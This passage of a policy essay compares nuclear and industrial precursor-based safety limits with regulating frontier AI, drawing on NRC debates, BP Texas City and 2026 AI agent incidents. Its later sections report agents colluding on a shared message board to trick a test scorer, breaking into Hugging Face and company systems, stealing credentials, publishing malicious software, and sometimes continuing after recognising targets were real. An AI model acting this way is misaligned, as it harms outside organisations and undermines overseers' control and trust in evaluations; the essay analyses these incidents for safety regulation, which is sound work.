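The sceptics' best reply is that a bad estimate can do more damage than no estimate. Suppose a developer reports a 1 in 20,000 chance of catastrophe a year, half of what its regulator allows, and its board approves the release with few questions. If there is a 10% chance that the estimate rests on a serious mistake, and the true figure would then be 1 in 100, the overall probability is about 1 in 1,000. That is ten times the limit, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. Without the reassuring figure, the board might have looked for such a mistake.

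A safety case without numbers can mislead in the same way. Safety engineers call documents that rubber-stamp a decision "paper safety", and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* warns that AI safety cases could become this. Good outside reviewers would help with both problems, if companies let them see enough. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of OpenAI's four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read its internal messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

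A weak estimate is most dangerous when a company treats it as permission to release a model, and a regulator could refuse to accept it as permission. An estimate above the limit would stop a release, while an estimate below it would only allow the developer to present its safety case. A mistaken estimate alone could then not get a dangerous model released. The rule would still hold back some safe models whose developers had been too pessimistic, and developers would still have a reason to estimate low.

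## How US nuclear regulators decided the same question

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American nuclear plants, debated from 1986 to 2001 whether to add a precursor goal to its harm goals. The precursor was core damage, meaning severe damage to the reactor's fuel. Core damage can lead to a large release of radiation, but it may hurt nobody if the containment, the sealed structure around the reactor, holds. The NRC could estimate the frequency of such accidents far better than anyone can estimate the frequency of an AI catastrophe, so its debate is a good test of whether a precursor goal adds anything to a harm goal.

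### The health goals of 1986

In a 1986 policy statement, the NRC's commissioners set two aims. People who live near a nuclear plant should bear no significant extra risk to life and health, and the risk to society should be comparable to or lower than that from competing ways of generating electricity. *Elevation of the Core Damage Frequency Objective to a Fundamental Commission Safety* (Callan, 1997), a paper to the commissioners from the NRC's executive director, gives the two numbers they attached to these aims. An average person near a plant should have a risk of dying promptly in a reactor accident no greater than 0.1% of the risk of dying in all other accidents. The local population's risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be no more than 0.1% of its risk from all other causes.

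These health objectives are harm targets. NRC (2026) reproduces the commonly used yearly figures in its replies to public comments on a later rule: 5 in 10 million for an early death and 2 in a million for a fatal cancer.

Nobody could check figures this low by counting deaths. Stein (2022) argues in *Quantitative Health Objectives in a Performance-based Regulation* that normal variation in cancer rates would hide the extra risk. The yearly figure for cancer implies that about 1 person in 500 dies of cancer each year. Among 100,000 people near a plant, that is 200 deaths a year, and the objective allows the plant to add one more every five years. Chance alone would typically move the yearly total up or down by about 14.

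The NRC therefore relies on models. In a probabilistic risk assessment, analysts trace the sequences of equipment failures and human errors that could cause an accident, estimate how often each would occur and add up the results. They can stop at core damage. To estimate deaths, they must also work out whether the containment would hold, how much radioactive material would escape and where it would go, and each step adds uncertainty.

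In the 1986 statement, the commissioners also said they intended to provide reasonable assurance that no severe core damage accident would happen at an American plant, but they didn't make this a goal or give it a number. In separate views attached to the statement, Commissioner Bernthal called for a core damage goal and implied a figure of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year (one reactor operating for one year). If 100 reactors exactly met that figure, they would average one core damage accident a century between them.

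### A benchmark without the status of a goal

In 1987, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a group of experts who advise the commissioners, proposed Bernthal's number as a subsidiary objective, a secondary target to help judge whether plants meet the health goals. The commissioners approved it as a subsidiary benchmark in June 1990.

At first, the NRC used its safety goals to examine regulations and other general matters, not to make decisions about individual plants. The core damage figure helped the staff decide which proposed improvements to existing plants would reduce risk enough to deserve a closer look. By 1997 the staff also wanted to use the figure to judge changes that plant owners proposed to their licences.

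A second precursor guideline, which the 1986 statement had suggested for further study, would have limited the chance of a large release of radiation to 1 in a million per reactor-year. The staff spent several years trying to define a "large release" but stopped in 1993, because every definition they considered would have made the guideline significantly stricter than the health objectives.

The regulators later concluded that a limit of 1 in 100,000 on large early releases would be consistent with their harm target, the health objective for early deaths. These releases happen before people nearby can evacuate and could cause early health effects. The older guideline had limited a precursor about ten times more strictly than the harm target seemed to require, and the regulators could not justify the difference.

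The core damage figure had the same weakness, since it was also stricter than the health objectives for some plants. Regulators kept it partly because it was only a benchmark, so a plant could miss it without breaking a rule.

### The case for and against a core damage goal

In August 1996, the advisory committee went further and recommended that core damage frequency become a fundamental safety goal, equal in status to the health goals. The NRC's chairman asked the staff for the arguments for and against, and Callan replied in September 1997.

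He gave three main reasons in favour. The goal would make clear that the NRC wanted to prevent core damage whether or not it harmed public health. The public might understand it more easily than one set as a fraction of the cancer rate. Estimates of core damage risk would also be more certain because they leave out what happens after the core melts. Together with the health objectives, the goal would show how much safety should come from preventing accidents and how much from limiting their effects.

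The reasons against the new goal were also practical. Some plants that met the health objectives would fail it. The Nuclear Energy Institute, which represents the industry, wanted the goals to stay focused directly on public health. The staff already used the figure of 1 in 10,000, so making it a goal would change little in their work.

Callan also warned that a core damage goal without a containment goal would favour prevention too heavily. A plant that rarely damaged its core could have a poor containment and still meet the health objectives. The invented plants in the table illustrate both this problem and the complaint about strictness. The table uses a core damage goal of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year and a limit on large early releases of 1 in 100,000, which roughly matches the health objective for early deaths.

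| Plant | Core damage per reactor-year | Share of core damage accidents that cause a large early release | Large early releases per reactor-year | Meets the core damage goal | Meets the release limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong containment | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 | No | Yes |
| Weak containment | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 20,000 | Yes | No |
| Useless containment | 1 in 100,000 | All | 1 in 100,000 | Yes | Yes |

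Supporters of a harm goal would defend the plant with the strong containment. It already protects its neighbours as well as the limit requires, yet a core damage goal would force its owner to spend money on prevention. But 100 such plants would together have one core damage accident every ten years on average, and the public would have to trust the containment to hold each time.

Callan's remedy was to consider a goal for large early releases alongside the core damage goal. The plant with the weak containment would fail the release goal, but the one with the useless containment would still meet it, even though its safety depends entirely on its core damage estimate being right. As with break-ins by AI agents, only a limit on the escalation probability would guarantee a second barrier.

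Callan recommended that the commissioners put off the decision. He thought that if they reopened the policy statement, they should also consider its other gaps. The statement had no goal for contaminated land, though the Chernobyl accident had shown how much that could matter. It used yearly averages, so it could miss short periods of much higher risk, such as when a plant lowers the water level in its cooling system for maintenance. One of its two aims concerned society as a whole, but in practice the NRC calculated the risk to an individual.

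### The vote of June 2000

The staff's 2000 proposal was much weaker than the advisers' idea. The staff no longer wanted to make the figure of 1 in 10,000 a fundamental goal. They proposed to keep it as a subsidiary objective and to elevate only the existing intention to prevent severe core damage, which would become a qualitative goal.

The commissioners rejected even that by three votes to two (NRC voting record, *Modifications to the Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement*, 2000). Commissioners Diaz, McGaffigan and Merrifield voted against the change, and Chairman Meserve and Commissioner Dicus supported it. All five agreed to keep the number as a subsidiary objective.

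In the majority, Diaz thought the 1986 statement was already clear about preventing core damage. He also thought another goal might confuse the existing structure, in which goals came in matching pairs, one about individuals and one about society, each with its own number. Merrifield considered the existing goals an adequate basis for the subsidiary numbers. McGaffigan agreed with both and wanted only a modest update. None of them argued that core damage was unimportant.

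Meserve voted for the change in wording but opposed making the number a fundamental goal. He worried that people would treat it as a limit and "tweak" their models to meet it. In an invented example, a plant has an estimated core damage frequency of 1.2 in 10,000 a year, and half of that comes from accidents in which operators fail to start a backup pump in time. If the analyst changes the assumed chance of that failure from 1 in 50 to 1 in 100, the estimate falls to 0.9 in 10,000 and the plant meets the number, although nothing about the plant has changed.

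This is a serious objection to a strict limit on any modelled number, but not a reason to prefer harm goals. An estimate of deaths depends on the same assumptions about pumps and operators as an estimate of core damage, plus others about the containment, the weather and the evacuation, so someone who wanted a lower result would have more assumptions to adjust.

The commissioners also instructed the staff, in *Staff Requirements* (Vietti-Cook, 2000), to make clear in the revised statement that safety goals are "goals" and not limits. A plant that missed a goal would not automatically have to take action.

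### The three-region proposal

Most members of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards thought the NRC needed limits as well as goals. The law requires the NRC to ensure "adequate protection" of the public, and the agency had long treated a plant that met its regulations as adequately protective. But it had begun to rewrite those regulations using risk estimates. In *Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement*, a letter of April 2000, the majority argued that once the regulations could change in this way, meeting them would no longer have a clear meaning. They proposed sorting individual plants into three regions.

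| Region | Core damage per reactor-year | Large early releases per reactor-year | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above about 1 in 1,000 | Above about 1 in 10,000 | The owner must reduce the risk, even if the plant meets every other rule |
| Middle | Between the two boundaries | Between the two boundaries | The NRC weighs the costs and benefits of further improvements |
| Safe enough | Below about 1 in 10,000 | Below about 1 in 100,000 | The NRC accepts the plant if it also meets the regulations |

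The structure resembles Britain's, where a risk can be intolerable, broadly acceptable or in between. The committee was unsure of the upper boundaries. It set them at ten times the lower ones because it thought this would match the safety that the existing rules achieved, and it asked the staff to study the question.

The majority also wanted lower limits and more layers of protection for plants whose risk estimates were more uncertain. They saw no technical way to work out the right balance between preventing accidents and limiting their effects, so they thought the commissioners should set it as a matter of policy.

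They suggested that the NRC might also need a cap on temporary increases in risk. Suppose a plant has a core damage frequency of 5 in 100,000 a year, and maintenance makes core damage twenty times as likely for one week. That week adds about 2 in 100,000 to the yearly figure, bringing it to about 7 in 100,000. The yearly limit of 1 in 10,000 would therefore allow the maintenance despite the temporary increase in risk.

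Three members of the committee, Shack, Barton and Bonaca, disagreed with the proposal. They thought people often take numbers in high-level policy to be more precise than they are, and then pay too much attention to one part of a decision. They also thought that limits on temporary risk might force owners to defend whatever value the "PRA of the hour" (probabilistic risk assessment) produced. They preferred to keep numbers in guidance documents and have the staff work on inspections, maintenance and better standards for the models.

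The commissioners sided with the dissenters. Meserve saw merit in the three regions but wanted more experience with risk-based regulation first, and McGaffigan called the idea premature.

### What became of the revised statement

In April 2001 the commissioners rejected the staff's rewritten policy statement by four votes to one, with only Dicus approving it, according to NRC's *Modified Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement* (2001). Merrifield conceded that the staff had done what the commissioners asked, but he and Meserve thought further work on it would take effort away from more important reforms. Diaz thought the new version added nothing to the goals and could unsettle other work. McGaffigan pointed out that few people had attended the one public meeting on the subject, in November 1999, and that outsiders had shown little interest in a revision. All four left open the possibility of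 a larger revision later.

After fifteen years, the official goals still concerned only health, and the core damage figure remained in the staff's guidance. Supporters of harm-only targets can cite the goals, but the guidance, which supports precursor limits, seems to me the better evidence because it shows what the staff needed to make decisions. But the NRC never tested a strict limit on core damage, so we can't tell from its history whether one would have worked.

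### Part 53 and reactors without a core to damage

The NRC returned to the question when it wrote rules for new kinds of reactor. Those rules, *Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Advanced Reactors* (2026), known as Part 53, took effect on 29 April 2026. Companies can still apply under the two older sets of rules instead, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026).

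Part 53 contains no overall numerical limit of either kind. *Safety criteria for licensing-basis events other than design-basis accidents* (eCFR) requires an applicant to analyse the risk to the public using "comprehensive risk metrics". The results must satisfy "risk performance objectives" that the NRC finds acceptable and provide an appropriate level of safety. The section doesn't mention the health objectives or core damage, and it leaves the applicant to propose what to measure and what value to meet.

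An earlier draft would have put the health objectives into the rule. The commissioners rejected this because it could have been too inflexible for new designs, according to *A Proposed Hierarchical Safety Goal Framework for Japan* (Zheng, Narukawa and colleagues, 2026). The Nuclear Energy Institute was among the draft's opponents. In 1997 it had favored health goals over a core damage goal, but it didn't want the health goals to be binding.

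The NRC explained in its replies to comments that the health objectives remain one acceptable choice. An applicant could also use core damage and large early release frequencies, but these don't suit every design. The NRC recognised that "core damage" may have no meaningful definition for some reactors, such as those that use molten salt. In some of these designs the fuel is already liquid, so melting can't mark the start of an accident. The health objectives still applied when the technology changed, but core damage no longer made sense as a precursor, despite decades of use.

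However, the NRC kept the principle behind the core damage goal. Part 53 forbids applicants from relying exclusively on a single engineered feature, human action or operating procedure to handle the whole range of possible accidents. The NRC was concerned that an applicant might otherwise only try to prevent accidents and do nothing to limit their effects, or the reverse. The staff gave a similar warning in 1997, but the NRC now addresses the problem with a direct requirement instead of a frequency goal. The plant with the useless containment satisfied the pair of numbers, but the requirement would rule it out if its owner had no other way to limit the effects of an accident.

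Some commenters on the draft thought this flexibility had drawbacks. One feared that vague requirements would make it harder to ensure that new reactors were as safe as existing ones. Another argued that a company could not realistically develop a new measure of risk and win approval for it within a single application, given how long the NRC had taken to develop its own. The NRC replied that companies could use the existing health objectives and that it would publish guidance. In August, it issued for comment its *Draft Regulatory Guide* (2026), which describes acceptable measures and objectives.

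The NRC also agreed to rely on guidance instead of a fixed number elsewhere in Part 53. The draft had required NRC approval when a plant's safety margin changed by 25%. One commenter objected that a firm threshold could affect how much margin companies claimed or built into their designs. The NRC accepted that the number could cause practical problems and revised the rule.

### Fukushima and a proposal for Japan

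The 2011 accident at the Fukushima Daiichi plant exposed a different weakness in health goals. Zheng and colleagues point out that radiation did limited direct harm to health, but the accident contaminated large areas, forced many residents to leave for years and did enormous economic and social damage. A goal based only on radiation deaths would have missed most of this harm.

A regulator could respond with a broader harm target, such as a limit on the frequency of accidents that make land uninhabitable. Japan's interim goals include something similar. They limit each person's risk of early death or fatal cancer to 1 in a million a year, and apply the same limit to the frequency of accidents that release more than 100 terabecquerels (a unit of radioactivity) of caesium-137, which stays in the soil for decades. Such a release is a precursor to deaths, but it is very close to the harm itself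 if the regulator also counts lost homes and farms.

But a broader harm target requires a model of the extra harm. In 2000, the NRC's staff advised against a goal for contaminated land because the available methods had significant weaknesses. A core damage goal doesn't need such a model, because it limits the accidents that could contaminate land, kill people or force a city to evacuate, even if nobody can calculate how often each harm would follow. Fukushima therefore supports precursor limits as well as broader harm targets, at least where several kinds of harm begin with the same event.

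Zheng and colleagues also explain why Japan should not simply adopt the 1 in 10,000 target. Japanese utilities already estimate core damage frequencies of between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million per reactor-year, so they would meet the target easily, have no reason to improve, and might come to believe that meeting it made them safe. If the target were 1 in a million, utilities might tailor their estimates, consciously or not, to meet it. Zheng and colleagues call this the "curse" of the strict number. Meserve had the same worry, which grows as the target gets closer to what a plant can achieve.

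The proposal has two layers. In the upper layer, the regulator would set limits on harm to health and on large releases that every plant would have to meet. In the lower layer, each utility would propose its own targets for precursors such as core damage, set below its current estimates. For example, a plant with an estimated core damage frequency of 1 in 20,000 might adopt a target of 1 in 100,000. Every ten years, the utility would update its estimate using current methods and set a new target.

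The proposal would discourage utilities from improving only their models by requiring them to commit to real changes, such as new equipment or better procedures. The regulator would review both the changes and the calculations. This safeguard is sensible, but it depends on a regulator that can check the work. Japan's regulator currently mainly comments on the utilities' assessments and doesn't verify them independently, and the country has few specialists in risk models.

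A target that must always be lower than the current estimate has no natural stopping point. Zheng and colleagues also want to follow the British rule that safety improvements are not required when their cost is grossly disproportionate to their benefit. Requiring a lower number every ten years could conflict with that rule. The proposal is their own and is not Japanese policy.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

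The NRC set its goals in terms of deaths but found core damage a more practical measure for comparing improvements and judging changes to plants. An AI regulator that began with a yearly limit on mass deaths would probably also find it more practical to measure break-ins, escapes or thefts of model weights.

The warning about the containment also applies to AI, as does the worry about temporary risk. Some of the AI incidents of 2026 occurred during tests with badly configured environments. A yearly average could hide such periods, just as it can hide a dangerous week of maintenance at a reactor.

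The comparison is weaker where it depends on reactor physics. In most existing reactors, engineers can define core damage by the physical state of the fuel, and they know why fuel overheats and which systems must fail first. Whether an AI agent has broken into a system depends on whose permission it needed and what counts as access, so honest people could disagree. Core damage is also always a serious accident, while break-ins range from reading one file on an unprotected server to taking over a power station.

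Nuclear analysts also have decades of experience with risk models for plants that change slowly. They can test a pump thousands of times and use the results in the model of every plant that has one. AI developers have no comparable model of how an agent's escape leads to mass harm, and the next agent may behave differently from the last. The advisory committee's principle that greater uncertainty calls for a lower limit would make AI limits extremely strict, while the dissenters' view implies that a number from such an uncertain model should not be a limit at all.

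A limit on break-ins by AI agents would be easier to check than the NRC's limit on core damage. The NRC's figure limits an estimate, since a plant that met it would probably never have a core damage accident in its working life. The NRC can learn something from lesser events, which it studies in a separate programme, but it can't check the figure by counting accidents. Break-ins by AI agents have already happened several times in a year, so an AI regulator could compare a limit with actual events, and a developer could not meet it merely by changing an assumption in a risk model.

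Frontier AI may be most like the new reactors under Part 53, whose designs differ too much for one definition of a precursor to fit them all. The NRC lets each company propose its own measures for these reactors, much as AI developers choose their own thresholds. But a nuclear company must persuade the NRC that its measures are good enough before it can get a licence, while American developers of frontier AI need no such approval for their thresholds.

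## Whether small incidents warn of catastrophes

A limit on break-ins by AI agents protects the public only if fewer break-ins mean fewer catastrophes. Safety engineers have argued for decades about whether a workplace with fewer small accidents is also less likely to have a disaster.

### The accident triangle

The best-known answer comes from Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company. In *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931), he estimated that for every accident that caused a major injury, there were 29 that caused minor injuries and 300 that caused no injury. Safety trainers draw these numbers as a triangle with the major injury at the top. In 1969 Frank Bird studied more than 1.7 million accident reports and proposed a different triangle, with 10 minor injuries, 30 cases of property damage and 600 near misses for every serious injury.

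If such a ratio were fixed, a precursor limit would be easy to justify. Under Heinrich's ratio, 1 accident in 330 causes a major injury, so a company that halved its accidents would also halve its major injuries. The escalation probability would be the same everywhere, so nobody would have to estimate it case by case.

Heinrich's own claim was narrower, because his 330 accidents were all of the same kind and happened to the same person. If a worker keeps slipping on the same oily floor, it is mostly luck whether he bruises an elbow or breaks a hip, and cleaning the floor prevents both. The ratio is misleading when people add up accidents with different causes.

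Suppose a factory has 1,000 small accidents a year. Of these, 990 are cuts and slips, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing someone, and 10 are leaks of flammable gas, each with a 1 in 500 chance. The leaks make up 1% of the accidents but two-thirds of the expected fatal accidents. If a safety campaign halves the cuts and slips while neglected maintenance doubles the leaks, the number of accidents falls by almost half, but the expected number of fatal accidents rises by half.

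Fred Manuele, a safety engineer, has similarly criticised the triangle, arguing that serious injuries often have different causes from minor ones. He also pointed out that Heinrich's original records are lost, so nobody can check the ratio.

### The refinery with a good injury record

BP's refinery at Texas City had the same problem as the invented factory. On 23 March 2005, workers restarted a 170-foot distillation tower after maintenance. They pumped in flammable liquid for more than three hours without letting any out, while a faulty gauge showed the level falling. The tower overflowed, and liquid shot out of a vent stack that had no flare to burn it off. The vapour ignited, probably because of an idling truck. The explosion killed 15 people in and around trailers that BP had put near the stack, and injured 180 others.

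The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) found that a very low injury rate had given BP a misleading picture of the danger. In July 2004, the refinery's managers had told a senior executive that the rate was the "best ever". BP calculated the rate as injuries per 100 full-time workers a year, counting each death as one injury. A refinery with 2,000 workers that went from 20 injuries one year to 10 injuries and 2 deaths the next would therefore report a 40% lower rate.

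Other numbers at Texas City were getting worse. Incidents in which liquid or gas escaped from a pipe or tank rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. The same vent stack had released flammable material in eight earlier incidents, but the refinery's owners investigated only two as safety incidents, and three did not appear in any BP database. In the previous five years, the liquid in the tower had risen above the range of its gauge in more than three-quarters of start-ups.

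BP's executives considered stepping in at Texas City but held back because the injury rate had improved. The federal workplace safety agency also concentrated its inspections on sites with high injury rates, so it paid less attention to rare disasters. The CSB cited the safety expert Trevor Kletz, who had warned that most workplace accidents are simple ones like falls, and that a low rate of such accidents doesn't show that a company has its dangerous processes under control.

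An independent panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, examined all five of BP's American refineries. Izundu reported in the Oil & Gas Journal that the panel concluded BP had wrongly taken falling injury rates as evidence of acceptable process safety, which is the prevention of fires, explosions and chemical releases. The panel's report said that such accidents can be prevented (BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel, 2007). The US Chemical Safety Board found that BP and its contractor Transocean had also concentrated on worker injuries before the Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010, according to Insurance Journal (2012).

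### Counting leaks instead of injuries

BP had been tracking the wrong small events. Since the Texas City explosion, the oil industry has adopted measures that count events that can lead to a major release. The American Petroleum Institute published the best-known set in 2010 as Recommended Practice 754. Most of its four tiers roughly correspond to something that happened at Texas City before the explosion.

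| Tier | What a company counts | Rough counterpart at Texas City |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Large releases, or releases with serious consequences | The worst of the eight earlier releases from the stack |
| 2 | Smaller releases | Many of the 607 escapes of liquid or gas in 2004 |
| 3 | Challenges to safety systems, such as running outside safe limits | Start-ups in which the liquid rose above the gauge's range |
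| 4 | Weaknesses in maintenance and management | Two-thirds of the actions required after incident investigations still unfinished at the end of 2004 |

Events in the lower tiers happen more often, so managers can see a trend within months. The tiers also separate leaks from falls and cuts. This makes them closer to Heinrich's original claim than the injury rate was, because a small leak and a large one can have the same cause, such as a corroded pipe.

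Measures like these can also change what managers do. Texas City completed 95% of its process-safety tasks on time in 2002 but only 79% in 2004. The manager responsible said the figure had fallen since BP stopped using it to calculate bonuses.

The CSB counts the new standards among the industry's improvements since the explosion. But Texas City can't show how well such measures predict disasters, because investigators looked for warnings at a refinery they already knew had exploded. To find out how much a rise in leaks matters, someone would also have to study refineries where leaks rose and nothing exploded. The tiers also don't give the probability that a leak will escalate, so a company can see that its leaks have doubled without knowing whether 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000 of them would kill people.

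### Scoring a near miss

The NRC goes further and estimates that probability for individual events. It set up its Accident Sequence Precursor programme in the summer of 1979, shortly after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, according to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004).

Plant owners must report certain failures and shutdowns to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024), reviewers screen out about 85% of the reports, and analysts examine the rest. If an event could have started an accident, the analysts enter it into a risk model of the plant, along with every failure that accompanied it. They assume that all other equipment has its normal chance of failing. The model then calculates the probability that the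 event would have led to core damage.

For example, suppose a storm cuts off a plant's outside electricity while one of its two emergency generators is under repair. If the other generator has a 1 in 50 chance of failing and the last backup pump has an independent 1 in 20 chance, the event scores 1 in 1,000.

Some faults don't disrupt the plant's operation but leave it less protected. Analysts score these faults by how much they raised the probability of core damage while they lasted. If a broken valve raises the core damage frequency from 2 in 100,000 a year to 10 in 100,000 a year, and nobody notices for six months, the fault scores 4 in 100,000.

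An event normally counts as a precursor if it scores at least 1 in a million. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* calls an event an important precursor at 1 in 10,000 and a significant one at 1 in 1,000. The NRC reports significant precursors to Congress.

The most recent significant precursor on the NRC's 2024 list was at Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio, in 2002. Coolant had leaked through cracks in the lid of the reactor vessel, and its boric acid had eaten a deep cavity into the steel. If the lid had burst, cooling water would have poured out, and the plant would have had to collect it in a sump and pump it back. But debris could have clogged the sump, and the high-pressure pumps might have failed while recirculating the water. The NRC scored the combined faults at 6 in 1,000.

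The core at Davis-Besse was not damaged, so a count of accidents there would have been zero. A count of faults would have included several, but would not have shown that they were part of the same sequence that could lead to disaster. The score reflected that connection because the analysts had a model of how one failure leads to another.

An earlier event at the same plant is better evidence that precursors can warn of disasters. In September 1977, a relief valve at Davis-Besse opened nine times and then stuck open. Eighteen months later, the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island. The operators there misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. The NRC scored the Davis-Besse event at 1 in 1,000, but only after the Three Mile Island accident.

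The NRC has also used the scores to set a national limit on precursors. Its strategic plan in the late 1990s allowed no more than one significant precursor a year. In the 2002 fiscal year, NRC staff identified three events as possible significant precursors, but only Davis-Besse appears on the final list, so the industry stayed within the limit. A later limit allowed none. Both limits were measures of the NRC's own performance, and a plant that had a significant precursor had not automatically broken a rule.

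Adding up the scores also gives an estimate of core damage frequency. Suppose that in one year, 100 reactors have between them one event that scores 1 in 1,000 and twenty that each score 1 in 20,000. The total is 2 in 1,000, which over 100 reactor-years suggests a core damage frequency of roughly 1 in 50,000 per reactor-year. This is the earlier sum of precursor frequencies and escalation probabilities, with a separate probability for each event. The NRC uses the programme as a check on its risk models, but only a partial one, because the scores come from the same kind of model and may miss the same paths to core damage.

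The NRC's list contains 12 significant precursors from the 1980s, three from the 1990s and one from 2000 to mid-2024. This suggests that the plants became safer, although the NRC also changed how it screens events.

### The agent incidents of 2026

AI companies have begun to publish the kind of detail such an analysis would need. The table covers four incidents from cyber evaluations in 2026. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the first, and Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the other three.

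| Model | What the agents did | Harm | What limited it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly an OpenAI research model | Broke into Hugging Face and parts of OpenAI's own network | Agents took credentials and limited private data, and copied some private test data to a public page | Some agents refused to take part; Hugging Face, and later OpenAI, noticed |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company that shared its name with a fictional target, in four test runs | The model took credentials and gained access to several hundred rows of company data | The model kept to its task but didn't stop when it recognised that the company was real |
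| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package | The package ran on 15 real systems, and the model used stolen credentials to get further into a security company's network | The public software registry removed the package after about an hour |
| An Anthropic research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Unauthorised access to one company's systems | The model concluded that the target was real and stopped |

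In all four cases, the developer ran the models without its customer safeguards to measure what they could do. The agents were trying to solve hacking puzzles. Anthropic found no evidence of a model pursuing a goal of its own. Its models had been falsely told that they had no internet access.

The Hugging Face incident was by far the largest. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices studying the agents' behaviour (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). Greenblatt (2026) summarises their main findings. Between 7 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents that should have worked separately used a shared message board to help each other cheat on the test. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Their most common reason was to learn how the test's automatic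 scorer worked so that they could trick it.

Many of the agents already had the answers to their puzzles. They had read that the scorer would also check how they found those answers, but OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

This incident had clear precursors. An agent left the first message for other agents on 12 May, during training, and another reached the internet on 26 May. A team at OpenAI noticed some of this in late May. On 4 July, the agents' activity caused an outage in an internal software service. Staff repaired the service and restarted the tests, but the leaders who handled the outage didn't know about the message board or its importance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed or failed to act on several warnings.

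A limit of zero unplanned internet connections would have flagged the problem on 26 May, more than six weeks before the agents broke into Hugging Face's servers. Heinrich's triangle makes sense only if small and serious incidents share a cause, and the smaller violations do seem to have shared one with the break-in. OpenAI found that unauthorised messages between agents and attempts to probe the systems around them became more common during a training run that contributed to the model, and that training had reinforced some of the probing.

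Anthropic's incidents also had a shared cause, an internet connection that neither the company nor its testing partner knew was open. But they gave little warning because nobody was watching for them. Anthropic found them in late July, when it reviewed 141,006 test runs after OpenAI's disclosure, though the earliest dated from April. The two affected organisations it managed to reach had not noticed anything.

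### Whether these incidents can be scored

To score the Hugging Face break-in as the NRC scored Davis-Besse, analysts would have to choose a severe outcome, list the steps that could lead from the break-in to that outcome, and estimate how likely the remaining barriers were to fail at each step. Investigators can already do some of this for a modest outcome, such as the theft of one company's data, but they would mostly be guessing for an event that kills 1,000 people.

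Suppose a break-in like this could kill so many only if the agents turned to a dangerous target, gained control of it and got past the people who run it. An analyst might put the probabilities of these three steps at 1 in 1,000, 1 in 10 and 1 in 100, for a score of 1 in a million. If each figure could be ten times too high or too low, the score could be anywhere from 1 in a billion to 1 in 1,000. The NRC would report an incident at the high end of that range to Congress, but one at the low end would be far too minor for it to call a precursor.

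The hardest barrier to assess is the model's own restraint. Anthropic's three models all saw signs that their targets were real, but only one stopped for that reason. If these had been three trials of the same model, the 95% confidence interval for its chance of stopping would run from about 1% to 91%. But they were different models in different tests, and Anthropic warns against drawing firm conclusions from them. In the Hugging Face attack, some agents refused to join, while others had doubts but went ahead when another agent told them to.

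METR wants investigators to find out whether an agent would have behaved even worse under different circumstances, according to The Decoder. The probability that an incident escalates depends on the answer. But METR and Redwood's agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of safeguards and the extent of the break-in from their investigation, so they could explain why agents attacked but not how likely the remaining defences were to hold.

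Developers can measure how well some barriers work by repeating a test with a safeguard added. After the incident, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack the surrounding systems could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran them with the instructions and software that ordinary ChatGPT users get. This is useful evidence about one step on the path from small incidents to catastrophe.

OpenAI also calculated that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. This is weaker evidence, because OpenAI had used lessons from the same incident to improve that monitoring. A fairer test would use an incident that the monitor's designers had never seen.

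For now, a regulator could copy the oil industry's tiers more easily than the NRC's scores. It could count escapes from a sandbox, entries into outside systems, thefts of data or credentials, and cases in which an agent gained control of equipment that could kill people, with a stricter limit for each successive tier. Published accounts of the 2026 incidents describe events in the third tier but none in the fourth. Like HSE's limits on workplace chemicals, these limits would not depend on the probability of escalation.

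### Risks that leave few traces

Even good tiers would cover some dangers much better than others. Agents work on computers that a developer can monitor, and they make thousands of attempts, so their failures leave records. Criminals who use AI for ransomware leave fewer records with the developer, but their victims lose money and may report the attack. In both cases, a regulator can learn from repeated events.

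A single biological attack may give very little warning. Suppose that a model has 100 million users and ten of them seriously want to build a biological weapon. The developer can see their questions but not their intentions, and students and doctors may ask similar questions. If a monitor catches all ten but also wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 of the other users, it flags about 10,000 innocent people, and only about 1 flag in 1,000 points to an attacker. The attackers do the rest of their work in a laboratory that the developer can't see, and if they use a model downloaded to their own computers, the developer may not see their questions either.

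Biological attacks can still have precursors. In 1993, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo sprayed anthrax from a building in Tokyo. The strain was harmless. Neighbours complained of a smell, but the authorities didn't realise what had happened until years later. The cult released the nerve gas sarin in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Health officials or police might notice events like these, but an AI developer probably wouldn't see them in its logs.

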